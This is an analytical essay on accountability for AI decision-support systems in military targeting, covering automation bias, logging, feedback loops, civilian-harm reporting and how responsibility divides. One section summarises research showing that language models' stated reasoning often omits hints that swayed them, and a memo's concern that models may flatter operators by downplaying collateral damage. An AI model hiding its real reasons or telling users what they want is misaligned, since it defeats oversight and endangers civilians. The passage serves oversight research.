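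Later experiments changed the task instead of repeating the originals, and their results are also mixed. In the most relevant, Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable removed the difference. However, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, while giving them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

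Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy were slower. A targeting cell under pressure might not accept that delay.

The remedy probably works best when people believe that someone will examine their reasons. Ticking a box that says "I am responsible for this decision" is much closer to the hiring reminder. The difference may matter because students in Skitka's data who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

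### Explanations that people had no time to read

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, looked at moral choices directly. Seven health professionals in the Netherlands sorted patients in a simulated pandemic, sending each to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds for everyone. They did this first alone and then with software under three arrangements:

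- **The software advised and the person decided.** Participants felt in control, and five of the seven ranked this arrangement first.
- **The software took routine cases and passed moral dilemmas to the person**, who could take back any case. Most participants struggled to keep track, partly because the software could fill the beds they needed.
- **The software decided everything**, using values the person had entered in a questionnaire, while the person watched. Participants found this uncomfortable and felt least responsible for the patients.

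Participants could read explanations throughout but rarely did, mostly because of time pressure. One complained that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Afterwards, they all said explanations were useful.

The participants also mistakenly believed that the advice in the first arrangement represented what doctors in general would decide, and many saw a conflicting recommendation as a reason to change their minds. The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts, which a minute of training could have made clear.

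Even people who choose the values themselves may not foresee their consequences. In the second and third arrangements, a severely ill patient started with 3 points, a moderately ill one with 2 and a mildly ill one with 1. Each priority the participant had chosen (by age, profession, gender or family) then added or subtracted 0.25. A total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and one from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

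Suppose a participant gave priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents. A severely ill, childless retired teacher of 70 would score 2.25 and go to the ward, while a 40-year-old nurse with children and an illness of average severity would score 2.75 and go to intensive care. The published formula would send the teacher to the ward even if intensive care had empty beds. I doubt most people who chose those priorities would have wanted that. Working through a few such patients would show them the problem better than a description of the formula.

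This study was small and exploratory. All participants tried the arrangements in the same order, one missed the second because of a technical fault, and the main evidence came from interviews. But the study gives a good reason to put explanations into training, when people have time to think about them. It also suggests that helping to choose a system's values is not enough to make operators feel responsible, because none of the participants felt that the questionnaire had given them control.

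### Are a language model's stated reasons the real ones?

Instructors can only teach how a system reasons if they can find out. They can read the weights in a scoring program, but with a language model they may have little more than the reasons it writes out, which could differ from whatever produced the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

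The same year, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for a similar problem without planting hints. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and counted cases in which a model systematically gave contradictory answers and justified each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. A model can therefore be almost perfectly consistent on one test and still fail to mention most of the hints that swayed it on another. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages matter less than the difference between the two tests' results.

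In a targeting cell, the hint might be a line in the prompt that reveals what the commander wants. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a model may give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down collateral damage. They want the Pentagon to preserve readable records of a model's reasoning, and suggest that it could require suppliers to make those records accurately reflect that reasoning.

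The Pentagon would need a test to enforce such a requirement, and instructors could use the same test. They could give the model the launcher case twice, adding the second time that the commander is keen to strike. If "strike now" moves to the top and the stated reasons mention only the satellite image, trainees will have seen that a commander's preference can change the model's recommendation without appearing in its explanation.

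### Move 37

Even perfectly trained operators would face a problem, because the most valuable advice may be advice that no expert understands. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* starts from a 2016 match in the board game Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and AlphaGo calculated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentators suggested that the move had won the game.

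Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to show it too. A system might recommend sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry. The commander can't judge this advice by the usual principles, because it contradicts them. According to Simpson, the commander can only go by how reliable the system is in general. The people who tested and authorised the system are mainly responsible for that, so a commander who uses it as directed deserves neither blame if the advice turns out badly nor praise if it turns out well.

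But a commander should want to know how often the system has been right when it surprised people, which seems more useful than its general reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that 950 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are good and 50 are bad. Experts find 19 of the good ones (2%) and 30 of the bad ones (60%) absurd. Then 30 of the 49 absurd-looking recommendations, or 61%, are bad, even though the system is right 95% of the time. An army could record how often surprising recommendations turn out to be right in exercises, and commanders could learn that record.

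Simpson accepts that training builds a track record, but argues that it cannot remove the need for trust because a real enemy adapts. This also limits the comparison with Go. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played itself 4.9 million times under fixed rules and with a clear winner each time, and no army can practise a war that way.

The main difficulty in applying Move 37 to moral advice is that Go has an agreed goal, while moral advice depends on how outcomes are weighted. AlphaGo was designed to prefer a 90% chance of winning narrowly to an 89% chance of winning by a lot, and Simpson points out that such design choices matter far more outside a game. If the system ranks "strike now" first because it has predicted the crew's behaviour better than any officer could, deferring to it may be wise. But the commander has no reason to defer if the option ranks first because the system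 gives little weight to civilian deaths, since predicting well doesn't show that this weight is right.

So a commander might reasonably follow a plan for moving troops that nobody fully understands, if similarly surprising plans have usually turned out well and failure would be tolerable. By contrast, somebody can usually check a claim that a particular building is empty, and the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Simpson thinks commanders even have a duty to follow advice that nobody fully understands when their forces know that it will achieve the objective better and with less risk to troops and civilians, though in war they will seldom know that.

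### Judgement when the system is opaque

Wood and Rebera start from the opposite default, that nobody should deploy a system whose workings are opaque, other things being equal. But they think an officer can sometimes use one responsibly by relying on virtue and practical judgement, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation without consulting a rule. On this view, an operator can learn from subtle cues what a system is likely to do and when it is near its limits, as a skilled handler does with an animal.

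They also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A commander who faces one attack may cope alone, but a second front and sabotage in the rear could leave too little judgement for any decision. The commander should then hand over a limited task to the AI, such as intercepting incoming missiles, if simpler systems and other people can't take on the work.

The comparison with animal handling is weak in one respect, because a dog's character changes little in a month, while a supplier may retrain the model in that time. Wood and Rebera note that retraining within weeks or months may leave no time for a full review. The operator's feel for the system could then be out of date without any outward sign. After each significant change, operators would need at least a short requalification, using old cases to show whether the system's advice has shifted.

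Leaving the decision to the commander's sense of fatigue is also risky, because people whose judgement is failing are bad at noticing it. Wood and Rebera rely on superiors to take the decision away from officers who lack the necessary character, and to step in when subordinates are in distress. That helps, although in a crisis the superior may be just as tired.

### Does reliance wear away moral skill?

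*Moral deskilling* is the loss of moral judgement through lack of use. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, think this could happen even if AI improves decisions (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, 2026). Following Aristotle, they argue that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating and acting, so officers who regularly leave deliberation to software get into the habit of deferring to it. They add that officers will sometimes have to plan without AI and will then need the skill they have neglected.

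We can't tell from this philosophical argument how fast the skill would fade. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* reports related evidence that systems which gave direct answers, instead of helping people deliberate, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later went wrong, people were worse at spotting even obvious errors. This evidence concerns vigilance more than moral judgement, but an officer who has stopped looking for factual errors is unlikely to be looking for hidden value choices.

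The worry also assumes that officers would otherwise get good practice. Many analysts in a large headquarters used to handle one small part of each target and may never have considered the whole decision. Software that displayed its trade-offs could be an improvement for them. The danger seems greater for new officers, who might never develop their own judgement to compare with the machine's.

Wood and Rebera reply that their default protects skill, because officers would use opaque systems only when they had to. They imagine a meter of judgement that runs from 100 down to 0. An officer who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, because a higher reading would mean the officer delegated too early. This rule makes sense for preserving skill, but it seems dangerous in a targeting cell, where an officer close to 0 would have almost no judgement left if a school bus appeared unexpectedly.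 Wood and Rebera also concede that they have no sure way to stop the decay of a skill that officers always hand over first.

The default is also far from current practice, in which armies buy these systems for everyday use. Given that, the remedy Ringquist and Thompson propose looks more realistic. They want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI, and they want the training with AI to teach officers not to rely on it too much. In a simple version, officers would rank the options themselves before seeing the machine's list. If the school kept those rankings, it could compare them from year to year to find out whether judgement was declining.

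### What armed forces teach now

Much of the training that Ringquist and Thompson describe is general. The US Army's 2025 guide to data literacy for commanders and staff describes seven kinds of bias, including automation bias, and army doctrine warns people to guard against biases. In Skitka's experiment, naming the errors and explaining how to avoid them helped somewhat, but an instruction to verify did not. A warning in doctrine therefore probably achieves little by itself.

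Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to train operators, commanders and technical staff in how decision-support systems fail, since its directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover such systems. Their list of failures includes enemy tampering, flattery of the user and a bias towards escalation. It covers the limits of a system well but has less on the values that the system applies when it works as intended, which operators would also need to know.

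Operators may also lack experience with the system. The number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so about half of them had known the system for less than nine months. If getting to know a system takes as long as Wood and Rebera's comparison implies, many people were passing on Maven's output before they could have known it well.

### Can training shift the blame onto the operator?

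An untrained operator who passes on a bad ranking can honestly say they didn't know the system couldn't count the residents. Training can take away that excuse, and if the operator also had the time and means to check, blame seems fair. The same applies to a commander who has learned that a system is unreliable in towns and uses it in one anyway. Simpson would excuse commanders only if they follow the guidance they have received, so better guidance leaves them fewer excuses.

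But training only helps operators who can act on what they learn. Simpson imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's gun engages 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. The operator formally approves every shot and has five milliseconds to consider each. Simpson thinks it would be "exploitative" to hold the operator liable, and training would not change that. The same is true, in a less extreme form, of an analyst who has 20 seconds for each name or who expects a reprimand for holding up strikes. Training given under such conditions would mostly let the army show an inquiry that its staff had been trained.

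The experiments also suggest that one mistake by a trained person is weak evidence of carelessness, because people who had just had the best available lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Investigators could give the same case, without revealing its outcome, to other operators with the same training and the same amount of time. If most of them also pass the recommendation on, the fault probably lies with the training, the system or the pace of work.

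## What can designers build in so that errors are traced and corrected?

Designers decide whether a system records the image, the list of residents, the ranking and how much time the first operator had. Investigators need all of these to show an old case to other operators. Designers and integrators also decide whether a person who finds a mistake can reach someone able to correct it, which the analyst who noticed the Minab school in 2019 could not do.

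### Four connected loops

Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, propose four feedback loops for tracing and correcting errors in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. The loops cover governance, design, development and operation, with operation the fastest and governance the slowest. People in the slower loops set limits for the faster ones and revise those limits when they learn what happened there.

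Heijnen and colleagues leave each project to decide who does what. For the launcher system, the arrangement might look like this:

| Loop | Who observes what | Who hears about it | What they may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Operators notice that the list never includes a warning to residents | Commanders, trainers and designers | How the unit uses the system, its settings, the training |
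| Development | Engineers find that the software fails a test or cannot meet a requirement | The design team | Code, training data, tests |
| Design | Designers, lawyers and users find that a requirement produces bad advice | Policymakers and the engineers | Requirements, weights, who does which task |
| Governance | Policymakers see the same failure in several systems | Everyone who builds or uses them | Rules, such as a ban on use in towns |

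In one example, car bombers keep attacking a military base, and the commander installs remotely operated guns that fire at vehicles once a guard gives the order. Lawyers review the guns before anyone uses them, and the review influences the design of the guard's screen and what the guns do if something fails. Once the guns are in use, staff monitor incidents and, based on what they learn, may retrain the guards, alter the guns or even reconsider the ethical guidelines.

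Heijnen and colleagues point out two stages at which people can easily make a moral decision without noticing. One is programming. If a requirement is vague, an engineer has to decide how a value should affect the software, so engineers need a way to send the question back. An engineer on the launcher system who didn't know how much a civilian death should count could then ask instead of entering 5. The other is configuration, when staff adapt a finished system to a particular mission. At this stage, a weight that a commander approved for open desert could end up being used in a city, and Heijnen and colleagues say that good methods for managing configuration are lacking.

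The proposal builds on a requirement from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. This seems too weak, because if five people in turn miss an error, an army could satisfy the requirement by naming the last of them. The loops also depend on openness and willingness to cooperate, which Heijnen and colleagues concede are rare in practice. They were still trying out the method on realistic cases when they wrote, and they report no evidence that it catches more errors than ordinary incident reports.

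### Testing human control before deployment

Designers can find some errors before they build the system. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into analysis, design and evaluation. The analysis covers the technology, the military setting, the points at which values conflict, and scenarios in which things go wrong.

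Van Diggelen and colleagues use "team design patterns", simple diagrams of which tasks people and machines do and when. In one pattern, a person makes the moral decision in advance, for example by forbidding a drone to fly low over civilians. In another, the machine only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and hands it to a person. Early decisions leave more time for thought, while late ones draw on better information, so they would usually combine the two patterns. A commander could approve how much weight the system gives to civilian deaths before the campaign and still decide about the apartment block on the day.

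They propose three measures for the evaluation:

- **Experienced control:** whether people say they felt in control.
- **Moral ability:** whether they had the expertise, time and information to decide well.
- **Values:** whether they afterwards consider the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

Moral ability seems most important for accountability. An analyst with 20 seconds for each name might report feeling in control, but would not have enough time or information. The values measure is weaker because it relies on people judging their own decisions.

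In a first trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot, searching for victims of an explosion. They said they had less control when the robot was out of sight because they didn't know what it was doing. Several also said they shouldn't have to approve many of the robot's actions to have control. The researchers turned both complaints into requirements for the next version, including one to limit communication. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake in such a mission, including speed and care.

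This method can find faults early with few resources, although a test with eight soldiers and one robot isn't enough to show that it works in general. The soldiers' wish for fewer approvals is also a warning that users may ask for changes that make a system more pleasant to use but a bad recommendation easier to miss.

### What a useful log contains

Once a system is in use, correction starts with a record. For the launcher, a log would need:

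- the images and database entries the system used, with their dates;
- the version of each model, its prompt, and the weights and thresholds, with the names of the people who approved them;
- every option the system considered, including those a rule removed;
- any warnings it displayed, and who dismissed them;
- what the operator and commander did, how long they had and what reasons they gave;
- what people later learned about the result.

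Such a log lets reviewers tell whether the system undercounted the residents or gave their deaths too little weight, since both errors can produce the same score on the screen. If "strike now" ranked first with 60 points, the log would show whether the system predicted 3 deaths at the approved weight of 10 or 6 deaths at a weight of 5. Whoever maintains the database is responsible for an undercount, and whoever set the weight is responsible if it is too low.

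Investigators can also rerun the case with the correct number of residents. If "strike now" then drops below waiting, the undercount alone explains the bad ranking. They can do this only if someone kept the old version of the software. A language model may also give different answers to the same question, so they would have to run the case many times and compare how often each option came first.

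Systems that set their own ethical weights would be harder to log. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous system could derive its own weights for protecting troops and limiting civilian harm by running simulated scenarios before it decides whether to fire. Nobody would have approved those particular weights, so the log would need to show the weights for each decision and who allowed the system to set them.

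A log is only part of accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a common division of the process into three phases: someone gives information, someone else questions them about it, and the questioner reaches a judgement that may carry consequences. A log helps with the first phase. For example, it could have shown whether the warning that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike concerned that building or appeared beside hundreds of targets. But if only the unit that made the mistake is allowed to read the log, no one else is in a position to question or judge that unit.

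### Showing doubt and asking for a first opinion

Besides keeping a log for use after a strike, designers can improve the operator's screen, which might prevent a strike. The launcher system could show that "strike now" drops to second place if more than 4 residents would die. It could also list each option it removed and the rule it applied. Operators would then not have to work this out themselves.

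Designers could add a button for reporting an option missing from the system's list of recommendations. If 40 operators in a month report that the list should have included the option of warning residents, the designers learn about a fault they could not have found by measuring accuracy, because every recommendation on the list might have been accurate.

All this takes up space and attention. The Dutch health professionals who sorted simulated patients rarely read the software's explanations because they were short of time. A targeting screen should therefore probably show only the doubts that could change the decision and record the rest in the log.

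Designers can also hide the machine's ranking until the operator has entered a first opinion, though this may not do much to keep the operator from deferring to the machine. In the simulated drone missions with random advice, participants always gave their own answer first, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

The stronger reason to ask operators for a first opinion is that it shows how the advice changed their decisions. Suppose operators change their minds 50 times in a month after seeing the ranking, and later checks show that 30 of the changes corrected a mistake and 20 introduced one. A log of final decisions would record all 50 simply as cases in which the operator agreed with the machine. If there isn't time to ask in every case, the system could ask in a random tenth of them.

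### Signing for the system

Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed a responsibility advisor to go with their ethical governor. Before a mission, it shows the person in charge the orders and limits that the system will follow and requires that person to explicitly accept responsibility for them. If someone later wants to override the governor, the advisor makes clear who would be responsible for the override.

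The advisor improves on a general reminder because its questions are about particular rules and come while the person can still refuse, though answering them could easily become a formality.

For the launcher system, the commander might sign a statement that gives the weight the system assigns to each expected death, warns that some records of residents are more than a month old, and limits the approval to open desert for 30 days. Investigators would then know what the commander accepted. The signature would be worth much less if the statement left out the age of the records, because the commander can't knowingly accept a risk they haven't heard about.

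In Arkin's design, the people who use the machine are asked these questions. The engineer who chooses a classifier's threshold and the office that maintains the target database could also be asked them, at an earlier stage. Otherwise, only the person closest to the strike would have signed the file.

### Asking operators where their responsibility stopped

A signature doesn't show whether people could in fact do what they signed for. Devitt proposes finding out through interviews, using an established technique in which researchers take a person through a decision step by step. The added questions cover three topics:

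- **Responsibility:** At what points did you feel responsible, and when exactly did you stop?
- **Agency:** When did you feel free to apply your own considerations?
- **Capability:** When did you have the skills and knowledge to decide?

Devitt would combine the answers with existing tests of whether operators understand the situation. If most analysts in an exercise say they stopped feeling free to disagree as soon as the ranked list appeared, designers know to change the screen that shows the list. The answers might also predict whom an inquiry would blame after a bad strike, and whether the blame would be fair.

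The questions are easy to ask and could be useful, but Devitt reports no trial of them. They also measure feelings, which can be misleading. The cadets who changed their moral choices on a robot's advice mostly gave reasons that didn't mention the robot. Researchers would need to compare the interviews with what the same operators did when the advice was wrong.

Devitt's other tool comes from workplace safety. Researchers working with the regulator in the Australian state of New South Wales built a scorecard for the risks that AI brings to workers, and Devitt suggests military versions of several of them:

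| Risk on the scorecard | Military version |
|---|---|
| People rely on the system too much | A targeting tool has been reliable in one setting, so staff stop checking |
| People use it outside its purpose | An army uses a tool for spotting passing civilians to target everyone in the area |
| People lose skills | Analysts get worse at judging whether a target is lawful |
| Connected systems do not work together | Allied forces' systems apply different values |
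| Nobody can check the output independently | A language model drafts orders, and staff pass them on without any means of review |

An honest assessment of this kind might have exposed the gap between the tool that held the 2019 note and the official target database. A completed scorecard could also matter in court, because it would show what officials knew beforehand. Devitt quotes a 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment in a case about soldiers' own safety. The court said a breach of duty was easier to find in decisions about training or equipment, made when there was time to assess the risks, than in decisions made in battle.

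But the scorecard is meant to protect workers. A well-rested, well-trained analyst who is satisfied with the job could still approve a strike on a school because the record is wrong.

### Measuring ethical difficulty in advance

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. It develops tests rather than autonomous systems. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the programme. According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the work has two phases over 24 months.

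One set of published results is close to the programme's aims. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested software for a simulated drone that searches for and marks targets such as mobile radars. DARPA funded the work, although the paper does not name ASIMOV. The researchers divided five principles of responsible AI into 135 things a computer can measure, such as whether the drone detects a particular vehicle.

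Each measurement has a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on factors such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest factor sets the difficulty, on the reasoning that success in thick fog proves little if everything else was simple. A drone that passes earns a score roughly equal to the difficulty. If it fails, it earns no score on that measurement, and its "confidence", the share of measurements it passed, goes down.

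This method can give a drone a higher score for failing a measurement. In the paper's example, three measurements have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. A drone that passes all three scores 30, the lowest of these, with 100% confidence. A drone that fails only the easiest one scores 50, the lowest difficulty it passed, with about 67% confidence. The method is defensible if buyers always look at both the score and the confidence, but a seller might advertise only one of them.

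Across 215 simulated set-ups, the drone identified objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present, a limit specific enough for a commander to act on. The software also recorded what the drone detected and decided, so engineers could tell whether a failure came from its vision or its reasoning.

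Some of what the benchmark measures as "ethical difficulty" is only loosely ethical. Fog and rain make a target harder to see, but a commander could face a serious moral dilemma in clear weather. The tests also varied the number of civilians and how close they were, which is nearer to the moral problem. Even so, someone has to decide how much difficulty each factor adds, and users can adjust the tables that set these amounts. Drinkall calls benchmarks of this general kind necessary but insufficient, which seems right. They can reveal a weakness before deployment, but they can't anticipate everything that happens in a war.

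### When approval counts as the truth

A feedback loop can make a system worse if it collects the wrong evidence. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. The operators reject 5 of the wrong ones and approve everything else. If the software treats approval as proof that a recommendation was correct, it records an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 20%.

The supplier then retrains the system on the 95 approved recommendations as examples of good advice. Fifteen of these, nearly one in six, are wrong, and the system learns to repeat those errors.

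The figures may then appear to improve. Suppose retraining removes the kind of mistake that operators caught and leaves the kind they missed. Of the next 100 recommendations, 15 are wrong, and the operators miss them all. The recorded error rate falls from 5% to zero even though 15% of the advice is still wrong. A commander who saw only the recorded rate would have good reason to trust the system more and check it less.

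An accurate recorded error rate wouldn't prove much either. If the operators in the first round had also rejected 15 good recommendations, the system would have recorded 20 errors, which is the true number. But it would have learned from 15 good recommendations marked as bad and 15 bad ones marked as good.

The simplest remedy is for people who haven't seen the operators' decisions to check a random sample of the approved recommendations. Of 30 approvals from the first round, about 5 would be wrong, which suggests roughly 16 errors among all 95 approvals. Adding the 5 errors that operators rejected gives 21, close to the true number. The chance that a sample of 30 would contain no errors is less than 1 in 100. But as the Israeli army's reported check of Lavender showed, even a random sample reveals only the kinds of error that the checkers are asked to look for.

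The checkers also need different evidence from what the operators used. If both look at the same seven-year-old picture, they will probably make the same mistake. After a strike, drone footage can show that a missile destroyed the building, and the software might record a success, but the rubble may not show who was inside. Relatives, hospitals, journalists and aid workers are more likely to know who was there.

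Their reports can't correct every kind of error, because nobody finds out how many residents a strike would have killed when the commander follows advice to hold fire, or whether waiting would have worked when the commander strikes. Reports from the ground are most useful for finding false claims about who was in a building, which are often the most important errors.

### What happened to civilian-harm reporting

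American law already requires much of this channel. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, the Pentagon must have a policy for letting the public report civilian casualties, identifying their causes and sharing the lessons. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to improve how it prevents and responds to civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) says the plan also called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. In the launcher example, such a map might have shown whether families were at home.

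A department-wide platform for data on civilian harm was due to open on 1 October 2025, but defence officials ended its funding before then. The committee in charge of the programme stopped meeting, and many of the specialist staff left or moved to other jobs. The DoD Inspector General found that none of the plan's 11 objectives was fully in place by the end of September 2025, and that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy. The Inspector General recommended a plan to comply with the law, but the responsible under secretary disagreed that the department needed one.

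| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm staff across the Pentagon | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Staff at Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |

The first two rows come from Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command had said it needed at least nine people and warned in a memo that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". The figures for the centre come from Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Turse also reports that the centre scrapped a database of harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments, and that officials said its remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike.

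The assistant might help nine people review more reports. But if it draws on the same databases as the targeting software, its assessments would not be independent evidence. An outdated record that labels a school as a barracks could cause the same error in both programs.

The Pentagon still counts some civilian deaths. It has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Designers can't tell from such a total which recommendation was wrong. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) noted in *From Promise to Peril* that, more than a year after American strikes hit a migrant detention centre in Yemen, the military had not released its assessments.

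The cuts alone do not explain Minab, because the school had stayed on the target list through 2023 and 2024, while the programme was growing. The reporting channel had also never worked well. Thompson and colleagues write that the military acknowledged very few cases of civilian harm even with procedures in place, and the DoD Inspector General found that the committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. But a system whose users approve bad advice depends on outside reports more than most systems do, and the Pentagon cut the staff who handled those reports while it was expanding Maven.

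The cuts may be partly reversible. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and Defense One reports that commanders supported the idea. However, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, which was part of an effort the country had co-founded.

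The Netherlands has moved in the other direction, with reforms that Thompson and colleagues say include ways for people to report harm and regular publication of assessments. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that it had offered an apology and compensation for a 2016 airstrike on a university building in Mosul, Iraq. The victims received an answer, but far too late for anyone to use it to correct a targeting system.

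### Secrecy, suppliers and blame

Armies have good reasons to keep targeting logs secret, because the logs could reveal how they find targets and who their informants are. But inspectors with security clearance from outside the unit that made the mistake could read the full log and publish error rates and causes without names or coordinates. The DoD Inspector General, for example, published its report on civilian harm with the sensitive parts blacked out. The inspectors, not the unit, should decide what to withhold, because some secrecy would protect the army only from embarrassment.

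The company that supplies the software may not be allowed to see the results of a strike, and the army may not be allowed to inspect the company's model, but they can still exchange test cases. If an inquiry finds 15 wrong recommendations, military staff could change the places and other identifying details, check that the software still makes the same mistakes, and send the cases to the supplier. The staff could then run the next version on the original cases before accepting it.

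The contract should also require someone to keep old versions of the model. The Pentagon's 2026 order that its vendors remove Claude made it harder for investigators to later rerun any recommendation Claude had contributed to. A copy in secure storage would solve this, if the supplier agreed to provide one.

The hardest objection to answer is that armies will use logs to punish operators. A log can easily show who pressed "approve", but less easily why that person had only 20 seconds. Fear of the log could also change behaviour for the worse. Cranefield and Oren cite earlier research in which people who expected to account for their actions became more cautious about change and paid more attention to irrelevant matters. Operators might also stop reporting their own mistakes, and designers would then lose the information they most need.

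Designers can reduce this danger by logging actions together with the working conditions: how many cases the operator had that hour, how old the data were and who set the quota. The same log should record every change to a weight or threshold and who made it.

Armies could also keep error reports out of disciplinary cases unless the conduct was deliberate or reckless. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown set out to find causes rather than assign blame, and it gave a much fuller account than anything published about Minab. But bereaved families may reasonably suspect that "learning lessons" means nobody will face consequences. An army that offers its operators confidentiality therefore also needs a separate inquiry that can gather its own evidence and recommend punishment, including for senior officers and suppliers.

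## How should the burden be divided between designers, operators and commanders?

Investigators who can recommend punishment still have to know what duties each person had before the strike. Some writers on military AI hold the commander responsible for everything, and others divide responsibility along the chain of command. On one philosophical account, the responsible person must have understood both the system and their own role in it. More recent proposals assign named duties at every stage of a system's life, or treat the integrator as a separate party.

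Three versions of the launcher case help to compare these answers. In each, the system ranks an immediate strike first, the commander orders it, and residents of the apartment block die.

- The map is out of date. The database lists the block as empty because nobody has updated the record for three years, and nothing on the screen shows the record's age.
- The weight is too low. The record is right and the system expects 6 deaths, but an engineer has set the weight on each death at 5 points. At 10 points, the weight the commander would have chosen, waiting would have ranked first.
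- The operator has 20 seconds. The record is wrong again, but a recent picture of the block, with washing on the balconies, is two clicks away. The operator passes on the recommendation without opening it.

### The accountability surface

In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel adapts the cybersecurity term "attack surface", the extent to which hackers can get into a computer system. An army's accountability surface is the degree to which people in it can be held to account for undue harm. It depends on the army's practice rather than its rules. An army can fail to hold people to account properly by blaming the wrong person or by doing too little, such as only scolding a soldier for a decision that killed several civilians. A system that rarely harms anyone can still shrink the surface if nobody is held to account for the harm it does cause.

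Holland Michel suggests listing in advance how a system and its users might fail, and asking who would be ultimately responsible for each failure. The three launcher cases are a short list of this kind. A good division of responsibility should identify somebody in each case who could have prevented the deaths.

Holding more people responsible does not automatically improve accountability. A diagram at United Nations talks in 2018 showed people involved at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, which suggested that each stage added accountability. Holland Michel replies that more points of contact may make it harder to work out who is responsible.

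If an army and a company jointly owe a family compensation, the more one pays, the less the other owes. Blame doesn't divide this way, because two careless people can each deserve full blame for their own carelessness. Discovering that an engineer was reckless doesn't reduce the blame a careless commander deserves. It is therefore more useful to divide the work of preventing errors, and blame can then fall on whoever neglected their part.

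### The commander answers for everything

Armies often say that final responsibility rests with the commander. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case made with Dstl, describes a hypothetical strike that goes wrong because the system had flawed data about civilian movements. It assigns duties to the developer and the military organisation too, but says commanders must remain "ultimately accountable" for their actions.

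The great advantage of this answer is that everyone knows beforehand who will have to explain a strike, and that person, the commander, has the authority to refuse it. It also treats software like earlier military technology. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* places AI in a line of weapons, from artillery to strategic bombing, that put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. It argues that AI speeds up this trend without fundamentally changing the moral structure that governs it.

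But a commander would need to know a great deal to carry this burden fairly. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law of war where it will be used, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and its operators' training. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* adds that command responsibility becomes hard to exercise meaningfully when a system produces targets faster than people can review them.

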